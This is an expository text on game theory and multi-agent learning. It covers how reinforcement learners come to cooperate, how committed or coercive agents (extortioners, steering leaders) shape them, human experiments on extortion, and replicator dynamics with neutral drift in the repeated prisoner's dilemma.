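With some exceptions, a learner will cooperate only if its partner's behavior depends on its own. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a learner with accurate estimates has no other reason to cooperate. But aspiration learners can settle into cooperation simply because its rewards satisfy them, and when defection damages a shared environment, the damage can deter defection as retaliation would. Cooperation therefore requires either that defection later reduces the learner's reward or that the learner isn't looking for anything better.

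Two Q-learners can sustain some conditional strategies but not others. They always abandon tit-for-tat, so Godfather can offer a learner lasting reciprocity of that kind when another Q-learner could not. Geng and colleagues showed that grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can both be stable between two Q-learners, because punishing also brings the punisher the most reward.

Learners might still be unlikely to reach these strategies by themselves. Littman and Stone's pairs of learners never did in the prisoner's dilemma, but they could not have, because neither kind of learner remembered its partner's move and so neither could retaliate. Learners that remember both moves have more varied results. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two Q-learners end in high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending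 on their learning rate and discount factor. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) credited only two of ten learning methods that do not use other players' payoffs with reaching good compromises against copies of themselves in many games of conflicting interest. One of the two was learning from satisfaction.

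Wolfe and Plotkin tested the argument harder by simulating 2,500 selfish learners that all played one another in the donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each learner had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, both random at the start. At every step, all the learners adjusted these probabilities in the direction that would most increase their own payoffs. This assumes they can work out that direction, which takes more information than their payoffs alone provide.

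The population ended in constant defection when all the learners adjusted at the same rate. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended close to a generous tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections. Both populations first became less forgiving, because the average partner at the start was no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Fast learners soon defected almost every time. But some slow learners that started out highly reciprocal still returned cooperation when forgiveness had nearly disappeared, and there were enough of them that the others did better by cooperating.

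The slow learners did temporarily what rule-followers do permanently. Once forgiveness had collapsed, cooperation no longer depended on some learners being slower than others. It still followed when Wolfe and Plotkin gave every learner the same low learning rate at that point. Varied rates did matter for recovery after Wolfe and Plotkin displaced some learners from generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied rates always returned to fully reciprocating cooperation, while populations with a single rate never did.

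The argument is therefore wrong that learners cannot sustain cooperation, but it gives some reason to doubt that they will do so reliably. Learners on their own need suitable memory, starting estimates or payoffs, or differences between them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and steady exploration, two Q-learners with one round of memory cooperate little under either of the cooperative strategies available to them. Godfather secured almost complete cooperation under the same conditions, and the results hardly varied across 100 runs.

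### How many committed cooperators are enough

One rule-follower can discipline one learner, but in a population each learner meets many partners. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) studied populations of 10,000 agents that included "zealots", who always cooperated. The other agents compared their payoffs with those of randomly chosen agents and tended to copy the more successful ones, so they learned by imitation rather than from feedback alone.

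In the stag hunt, almost none of the ordinary agents cooperated until zealots made up about 15% of the population, after which nearly all did. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding zealots had almost no effect. In the hawk–dove game, adding zealots reduced cooperation among the ordinary agents, because defectors did well by exploiting the zealots. These results match the best reply to an unconditional cooperator, which is to cooperate in the stag hunt and defect in the other two games.

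The figure of 15% depends on how strongly agents respond to differences in payoff and on the structure of the population. In a version of the model for very large populations, the threshold in the stag hunt was about 40% when agents responded fairly strongly and about 8% when they responded weakly, because agents that respond weakly often copy a zealot even when it is earning less. Learners that always chose the better-paying action would need many more committed partners. In Pradelski and Young's version of the stag hunt, where stag pays only if more than 60% of the others hunt it, a committed minority could not get such learners to switch from hare. On networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, Cardillo and Masuda found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose markedly once zealots exceeded about a quarter of the population.

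Agents committed to a conditional rule can help stabilize cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. Cooperation declined during the first week, as people learned to defect earlier in each game. But about 40% of the players refused to defect first, even though others exploited them, and cooperation then levelled off. According to the researchers' summary in Decision Science News, the players earned 84% of the highest possible total, and simulations showed that cooperation would have unravelled without enough of these resilient cooperators. The experiment does not show that a minority much smaller than 40% would be enough.

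Learners can also start cooperation that rule-followers then maintain. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), trained agents joined simulated conditional cooperators, players who contributed to a common pool if others did. The agents contributed heavily for the first seven rounds and then cut back. From about the tenth round, the conditional cooperators' contributions rose without that help.

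### How a few committed agents can undo cooperation

Committed agents can also do harm out of proportion to their numbers. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a large population of strangers who meet at random, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and move on. Before playing, each sees a few of the partner's past moves. Nearly all the agents maximise their long-run payoffs, but a small fraction are committed to fixed strategies.

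This small fraction is enough to undo two known ways of sustaining cooperation among strangers. The first relies on contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, so a single defection spreads through the whole population, and the prospect of this deters people from defecting first. Committed defectors defect regardless and so start the spread. The second keeps everyone exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that they are willing to treat partners differently according to what they have observed. Committed agents make a partner's record a clue to the partner's next move, and because the gain from defecting usually depends on that move, the indifference breaks down.

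Whether anything can replace these arrangements depends on the payoffs. Heller and Mohlin scale them so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects instead of cooperating then gains g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

If g is greater than l, constant defection is the only equilibrium that remains when committed agents are present, however many past moves people see. People then gain more by defecting against a partner who is likely to cooperate. This gives them more reason to defect against partners with good records than against those with bad ones, so constant defectors are protected by their bad records.

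If g is less than l, cooperation can survive when people see at least two of a partner's past moves. They cooperate with a partner who has no observed defections, sometimes defect against one with a single defection, and defect against one with two or more. If people respond only to what they see of their current partner, this is essentially the only arrangement that supports full cooperation.

With the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g = 1 and l = 0.5, so cooperation fails. In every donation game g equals l, which is the border between the two results. Heller and Mohlin's agents calculate rather than learn, but the result matters for learners too, because learners with accurate estimates will not keep cooperating if a constant defector would earn more than everyone else.

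Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved a related result for large anonymous groups in which each member might be a "bad type" that always defects. In such groups, rational members also defect nearly all the time. If a rational member secretly switched to constant defection, the group would behave just as it would with one more bad type. In a large group, 101 bad types are about as likely as 100, so the switch would barely change how others behave on average. Since a defector earns more than a cooperator in every round, rational members who cooperated more than rarely would gain by switching.

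Under their formula, rational members of a group of 10,000 can cooperate in at most about 24% of rounds if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and each member has a 1% chance of being a bad type. This percentage gives later rounds less weight, according to the discount factor. The limit falls to about 2.4% in a group of a million, and greater patience does not raise it.

Godfather could teach a learner because the learner's move determined how its only partner treated it next. In a large anonymous group, one member's move changes almost nothing about how others treat it. Identifying members does not always solve this problem. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that large groups cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can reward individual contributors. Penalizing individuals who do not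 contribute can make cooperation sustainable. A community can also split into smaller groups, as they noted in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), but its members then lose some of the gains from wider trade.

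## Coercive actors against learners

A *coercive actor* makes others worse off unless they yield, in order to gain a larger share for itself. It differs from a committed defector, which harms its partners whatever they do. Coercive actors are particularly dangerous to feedback-only learners, because harm that stops when a learner gives in tends to teach it to give in.

### Threats and baselines

Suppose a farmer owns the only bridge to the market and tells his neighbour he will close it to her unless she gives him a third of her crop. If he built the bridge last week and she has always taken the long road, closing it would leave her no worse off than before, so he is driving a hard bargain. If she has crossed freely for twenty years, closing it would make her worse off, so the same threat is coercive. His demand and her options are identical in both cases, and the only difference is the baseline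 from which we measure her loss.

People can disagree about the baseline. If the bridge stands on common land, she can argue that she was entitled to cross it from the first day, whatever she did before.

Punishment that upholds a shared rule can hurt a learner as much as coercion does. Suppose the villagers have agreed that everyone who uses the bridge helps to repair it, and the owner closes it to her because she did not. He is asking only for what the rule requires of everyone, including himself. Plain defection differs from both punishment and coercion. If he steals her corn at night, she could not have stopped him by agreeing to anything.

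| What the owner does | Does the harm depend on her choice? | Does refusing leave her below the baseline? | What he gains if she complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Yes | Yes | A larger share |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | No | A larger share |
| Punishment under a shared rule | Yes | Yes | Only what the rule requires of everyone |
| Plain defection | No | She has nothing to refuse | Nothing extra |

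A feedback-only learner in the neighbour's place would compare its payoff from paying with its payoff from refusing. Neither payoff depends on who built the bridge or when, so the learner would not make any of these distinctions.

### The arithmetic of extortion

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can dictate how the two players share their gains, whatever the other does. Let s_X and s_Y be the average payoffs per round of the extortioner and the other player. An extortion strategy guarantees that

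s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where χ is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner's gain above mutual defection is always three times the other player's.

The strategy depends only on the last round. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) gives general formulas for its probabilities of cooperating, which include a free parameter for how strongly it reacts. The table shows these probabilities for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with χ = 3 and the free parameter set to 1/26. The third column shows the difference between the extortioner's new probability of cooperating and its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

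| Last round (extortioner, victim) | Probability of cooperating | Change from last move | (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1) for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is the last column divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must then also average zero, so s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). This holds however the victim plays.

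If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds. The victim then averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in those seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. A larger χ gives the extortioner more and the victim less:

| χ | Extortioner's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
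| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Very large | close to 4.33 | close to 1 |

When the extortion factor χ equals 1, the formulas for extortion strategies can produce tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and extortion therefore use the same kind of conditional threat but demand different shares.

Here too, whether extortion counts as coercion depends on the baseline. A victim that gives in to χ = 3 gets 0.91 more than it would from mutual defection and 1.09 less than it would from mutual cooperation. The extortioner is offering a hard bargain if the two players have always defected, but it is threatening to take away something the victim already has if they have been cooperating.

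### Why a learner gives in

The extortioner fixes the ratio of gains, so a victim that tries only to increase its own payoff also increases the extortioner's, by 3 for every 1 it gains.

In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) studied a learner that repeatedly switches to a strategy with a higher average payoff until it cannot improve further. They proved that, against a fixed extortioner, this learner ends up cooperating in every round from any starting strategy, provided that T + S is greater than 2P. Earlier work had proved a similar result for players who do not discount the future. With discounting, extortion is possible only if the discount factor is high enough. For χ = 3 and payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the 2022 paper's equations require it to be at least 9/13, or about 0.69.

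The same pressure acts on a Q-learner. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 has always defected against the extortioner in the table. If it keeps defecting, its discounted total is 10. If it cooperates once and then returns to defecting, the total is 10.76, because the extortioner sometimes responds by cooperating. If it cooperates steadily, the total is 15.12. An extortioner can therefore draw a learner out of mutual defection, which two Q-learners often fail to escape by themselves.

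The last part of the lesson, to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, is harder to learn. Continuing to cooperate is worth 20.40, while defecting once and then cooperating again is worth 20.37. A learner with noisy estimates could take a long time to detect a difference this small.

A no-regret learner is safe from this kind of extortion, because it ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does.

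### Leading a no-regret learner

In other games, no-regret learners are easier to exploit. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, an opponent that knows both players' payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its *Stackelberg value* against any no-regret learner. This value is the payoff a player gets by publicly committing to the best possible mixture of actions, when the other player then makes its best reply. It is never lower than the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. To approach it, the opponent plays nearly the mixture it would commit to in every round and waits for the learner to find the best reply.

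The leader can do even better against many common learners. In the following game, adapted slightly from theirs, each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the leader commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle and the leader gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against either Left or Right.

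Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always takes the action that would have earned the most so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

1. While the leader plays Top, the learner plays Left. By round 500, Left has a running total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500.
2. When the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round. After 50 rounds its total is down to 0, and the learner moves to Right.
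3. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total is still −450 and does not catch up until the game ends. For 450 rounds the learner plays Right, which gives it 0 and the leader 2.

The leader averages 0.9 per round in a game where its Stackelberg value is 0. The learner's payoffs add up to 0, and it could not have earned more by playing any single action every round, so it has no regret.

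Deng and colleagues proved that this kind of manipulation works against every *mean-based* learner, one that rarely takes an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. Common versions of several standard methods are mean-based, including some for learners that see only their own payoffs.

A learner with no swap regret resists this coercion. The learner in the example would have gained 1 more in each of the 450 rounds it played Right if it had played Middle instead, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline explains that a swap-regret learner keeps a separate record for each action it takes. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle is ahead almost immediately, and the old total of −450 does not matter.

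The general proof applies the same idea separately to the rounds in which the learner chose each action. If an action was not close to a best reply to what the leader did in those rounds, the learner has swap regret. If it was close, the leader could have obtained about the same payoff by openly committing to the mixture of actions it played in those rounds, so it averaged no more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues also show that a no-regret learner with only two actions has no swap regret, so the cap covers ordinary no-regret learners in the single-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken.

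### What the cap does not prevent

The cap limits a leader to its Stackelberg value, but that value can be most or all of the payoff available to the players. In chicken, a leader that always fights can take the whole prize, and Bully exploited Q-learners in much the same way. Eliminating swap regret would not help the learner here, because yielding is already its best reply to a leader that always fights.

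The protection can also take a long time to take effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader gets 1 if the learner makes a mistake that lowers its own payoff by only a small amount ε. The Stackelberg value is 0, but if ε is 0.01 and the learner still has a regret of 0.005 per round, the leader can average 0.5. Hartline adds that games with private information or sequential moves require stronger conditions than no swap regret.

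*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that, without knowing the learner's payoffs, a leader has no method that secures the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. Even if the leader knows that the learner has one of only two possible sets of payoffs, some no-regret learner can keep it from finding out which in time. However, the paper also shows that a leader can succeed if it knows enough about how the learner updates, for example if the learner has two actions and improves its payoff at every step. A learner with a standard update rule may therefore reveal its payoffs as it learns.

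### Strategies that do not bend

A victim can also fight back by making extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu call a fixed strategy *unbending* if an extortioner playing against it earns less as the extortioner raises χ. An extortioner that adjusts χ to increase its own payoff will then lower χ towards 1, which gives an equal split.

One strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after defecting alone. It cooperates with probability 2/11 after cooperating alone and 4/11 after mutual defection. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it guarantees that its average payoff falls three times as far below 3 as its partner's. An extortioner with χ = 3 averages 2.5 against it, compared with 3.73 against a victim that gives in. The extortioner's average against this strategy is 2.38 with χ = 10 and approaches 3 as χ approaches 1.

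While it resists an extortioner with χ = 3, an unbending player gets 1.5, although it could get 1.91 by always cooperating. A feedback-only learner would therefore drift from resistance towards submission. To hold out, a player has to follow a fixed rule, or at least learn much more slowly than the extortioner. If the extortioner is equally fixed, both keep getting lower payoffs than they could.

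Chen and Fu note that win-stay, lose-shift can earn more than an extortioner when T + S is less than 2P. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, however, win-stay, lose-shift offers poor protection. An extortioner with χ = 3 earns 2.36 against it, and one with a larger χ would earn more.

Unbending players can also discipline partners who are not extortioners. Chen and Fu consider a learner in the donation game that responds only to its partner's last move. Against one class of unbending strategies, the learner does best by always returning cooperation, as long as the benefit of a donation, b, is at least 1.62 times its cost, c. A learner that moves gradually towards higher payoffs may still miss this best reply. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen against one of these strategies to learners that never cooperate after a defection. If they start by returning cooperation less than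 a fifth of the time, they gain at first by returning it even less.

Roemheld (2013) points out in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* that a victim can extort an extortioner in games such as chicken, where mutual defection gives a player less than it could guarantee itself.

### Extortion experiments with people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told whether they faced a person or a machine. Half played against an extortioner, with χ = 3 or a milder 1.5, and half against one of two versions of a generous strategy that never earns more than its partner. In all four versions, the students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

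The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. With χ = 3, the program earned 19.2 cents per round and the students about 12.8. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them twice as often.

| | Against extortioners | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over the whole game | 34.2% | 67.7% |
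| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |

Refusing to cooperate worked as a punishment. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had influenced them.

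Another possible explanation is that sixty rounds were too few for students to learn that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students, varying the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer.

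Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and students knew they were playing a computer. In that case, the extortioner averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. When students did not know they were playing a computer, generosity earned more even over 500 rounds, and cooperation with the extortioner showed no significant upward trend. People behaved more like feedback-only learners when they knew their opponent was a computer, probably because they had less reason to care whether a machine treated them fairly.

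This resistance resembles an unbending strategy, but it can discipline an extortioner only if the extortioner responds to its losses. The programs in these experiments were fixed and could not respond, and human extortioners do not always respond either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment with 49-round games in which players were offered a €10 bonus for outcompeting others. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less than generous players before the bonus and more after it. Their partners often retaliated, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

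People also try to extort one another without such a bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, they ended cooperation. Unequal power helps the extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in the stronger position averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not.

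### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

An agent that learns only from its own payoffs can discover how to extort its partner without following a fixed rule, if it accounts for how its moves change what the partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues studied extortion in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, using a donation game in which a player can give up 1 point to give its partner 2. Their "naive" learners update after each batch of games and treat the partner's behaviour as fixed. A "learning-aware" agent maximises its total payoff across many of these updates, so it can benefit later from what it teaches its partner now. Even learning-aware agents that started by always defecting learned to extort naive learners.

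When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. This may be because extortion earns nothing when both players attempt it. If both insist on χ = 3, each player's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero, and the players are stuck at mutual defection as long as their strategies stay fixed. But each can earn more against an extortioner by cooperating more. If both learn to do this, each gives up part of its own demand, and both payoffs rise.

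The agents still needed naive learners in their training. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved agents from constant defection towards extortion, and playing against other learning-aware agents then shifted them from extortion towards cooperation. A group of only learning-aware agents never got past mutual defection, because its members couldn't see a partner learn during their games and so couldn't discover that their own behaviour could influence a partner's.

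Meulemans and colleagues use the same two forces to explain an earlier method called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking some number of naive learning steps and chooses its own update accordingly. With only a few steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself an extortioner, and two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes easy to extort, so both agents keep trying to extort each other and end up with low payoffs.

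### Learning within a single game

These methods either separate fast learners from slow ones or make assumptions about how the partner learns. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents could learn to cooperate without either. Their agents are small neural networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round game, which lets them adapt to a partner during the game while their weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights between games, so each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

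The agents played half of their games against one another and half against rule-followers with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. They came to cooperate with one another under both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried, one standard and one new. To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in three steps:

1. **Adapting.** They trained an agent only against random rule-followers. It learned to work out its partner's rule during the game and switch to the best reply.
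2. **Extorting.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its habit of adapting.
3. **Cooperating.** They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during games, and training then reinforced the change.

Two further experiments each removed one part of the training setup. In the first, the researchers told agents at the start of each game whether their partner was another learner or a rule-follower, and if it was a rule-follower, what rule it followed. In the second, they took the rule-followers out of the training pool. Agents fell into mutual defection in both experiments. This fits the explanation, because the agents didn't need to work out their partner's strategy during the game, and so lacked the habit that an extortioner could exploit. For the new training method,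 the second experiment isolates the effect of removing rule-followers less well, because the researchers also changed the data on which they first trained the network.

In the third step, agents trained with the standard method moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues tested only one two-player game of fixed length.

Still, the results change the argument that learners get their order from rule-followers. The rule-followers here had random rules and did not teach cooperation. They gave the learners a reason to adapt. Adapting made the learners vulnerable to extortion, so each learner could influence the other.

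Agents that learn to cooperate in this way may still exploit weaker ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents cooperated with one another but still extorted naive learners. In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, though those partners earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods.

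## Cooperation and extortion under natural selection and imitation

Payoffs can change a population's behaviour even if no individual learns anything. Suppose every agent keeps one strategy for life, and agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit the strategy. Each agent follows a fixed rule, but the population responds to payoffs much as a feedback-only learner does, because strategies with higher payoffs replace those with lower payoffs.

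Imitation has a similar effect if agents tend to copy those who earn more. In a common model, agent A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(s × (A's payoff − B's payoff))),

where s sets how strongly agents respond to payoffs. With s = 1, A copies B 73% of the time if B earns 1 more, and 27% of the time if B earns 1 less.

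An imitator needs to know another player's action and payoff, whereas a feedback-only learner needs only its own payoff. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* questions whether people usually have the information that imitation requires. It cites an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of people's strategy choices, but also more recent experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what others earned.

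### The replicator equation

The standard description of selection in a very large population is the *replicator equation*. If a share x of the population uses a strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (average payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the population).

In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors playing the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each over a game, and two defectors earn 0. When the two types meet, the defector earns 3 and the tit-for-tat player loses 1. If tit-for-tat players make up 10% of the population, they average 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, defectors average 0.3, and the population averages 0.38, so the tit-for-tat share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1.1 − 0.38) = 0.072. If they make up only 5%, they average 0.05 against the defectors' 0.15 and die out.

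The threshold is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Sigmund gives the general formula, c(1 − γ)/(γ(b − c)), which becomes very small when games are long, so a small cluster of reciprocators can then take over a population of defectors.

### How far learning resembles selection

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that Bush and Mosteller's model of learning from satisfaction approaches the replicator equation as time becomes continuous. The learner's probability of taking an action corresponds to the share of the population that uses a strategy.

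We can see why from the updating rule given earlier. Suppose the aspiration level is no higher than the lowest payoff, so that every payoff reinforces the action that produced it. Let q be the learner's probability of cooperating, l its learning rate, and s_C and s_D the average stimulus from cooperating and defecting. Cooperating raises q by l × s_C × (1 − q) on average, and defecting lowers it by l × s_D × q. Weighted by how often the learner does each, the average change is

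l × q × (1 − q) × (s_C − s_D).

Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators in a population of cooperators and defectors changes in the same way.

Börgers and Sarin note that learning matches the replicator equation only under certain conditions, and the match fails when the aspiration level is higher. For example, two learners with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2 eventually reach full cooperation and stay there. The replicator equation predicts that cooperation in the same single-round game will always decline, because defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators.

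Chance also affects a learner more when it takes large steps. If every payoff reinforces the action that produced it, a run of early cooperation can lock the learner into cooperating before it discovers that defection yields a higher payoff. The replicator equation describes only the average movement, so it leaves out such runs.

Q-learners with memory also differ from populations in that they estimate the value of each move in each situation, while selection acts on the total payoff of a whole strategy. Two Q-learners that explore will abandon tit-for-tat, because they discover situations in which it prescribes the wrong move. A population that never makes mistakes can keep tit-for-tat, because those situations do not arise and so the flaw does not lower the strategy's payoff.

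### Neutral newcomers

The same fact makes every strategy in such a population insecure. In a population of tit-for-tat players, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an average of four rounds per game (γ = 0.75), everyone cooperates and earns 12 per game on average. If a few agents that always cooperate appear, they and the tit-for-tat players they meet also earn 12. Selection favours neither strategy, so their shares change only by chance, a process known as *neutral drift*.

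A defector in this population earns 7 from each tit-for-tat player and 16 from each unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 5/9 (about 56%) of the population, rare defectors earn more than 12 on average and begin to spread. If few enough tit-for-tat players remain, the defectors take over.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that a strategy that never randomises cannot be evolutionarily stable in this game. Their result cast doubt on Axelrod's case for reciprocity, which rested partly on the evolutionary stability of strategies such as tit-for-tat.

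Constant defection can also be invaded. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 4. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, also earns 4, so its share of the population can grow by chance. A third strategy cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. It loses the first round against a suspicious player, but both cooperate from the second round on, so it earns 9. It earns only 2.25 against a constant defector. Once suspicious players exceed about 26% of the population, the third strategy averages more than 4 and spreads.

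In an *indirect invasion*, a neutral newcomer drifts into the population and gives a second newcomer an advantage, which lets the second one take over. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that indirect invasions are possible from every equilibrium if another round is likely enough.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for these invasions in simulations with the same payoffs and the same γ. Each agent's strategy was a small program with a list of internal states, and each state specified a move and the next state to enter. Agents met in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to have offspring. One offspring in 10,000 had a random change to its program. These changes could add or remove a state, so strategies could become as complicated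 as necessary.

The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria but did not stay at any one. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

García and van Veelen do not give an average length for the cooperative periods, but the mutation rate allows a rough estimate. In a population of N, a single neutral mutant has about a 1 in 0.56N chance of drifting to a 56% share, and N/10,000 mutants appear each generation. Even if every mutant were an unconditional cooperator, one would drift that far only about once in 5,600 generations, whatever the population size. Most mutants are other strategies, so tit-for-tat would probably last longer. Cooperation based on other strategies may break down sooner.

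Short simulations can therefore make cooperation look permanent. David Fogel's 1993 simulations ran for at most 1,000 generations and showed cooperation emerging from defection, but García and van Veelen point out that they were too short to show whether it would collapse. Kristian Lindgren's ran for up to 90,000 generations, and cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

### What mistakes change

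Unconditional cooperators are neutral among tit-for-tat players only while nobody defects, and occasional mistakes change what each strategy earns. The table shows average payoffs per round in very long donation games with rare mistakes, for b = 3 and c = 1. The values come from formulas in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013). The extortioner demands twice its partner's gain (χ = 2).

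| Payoff to ↓ against → | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Extortioner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Extortioner | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When players make mistakes, two tit-for-tat players retaliate so often that they average 1 each, while an unconditional cooperator averages 2 against tit-for-tat. Selection then favours unconditional cooperators, which could spread only by chance when there were no mistakes.

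Win-stay, lose-shift does much better. Two such players soon repair a mistake, so they average 2. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a high payoff and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. The cooperator averages only 0.5, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread by drift. As Sigmund explains, defectors then find no easy victims. They can exploit a win-stay, lose-shift player every other round, but they average only 1.5 by doing so, less than the 2 that those players earn from one another.

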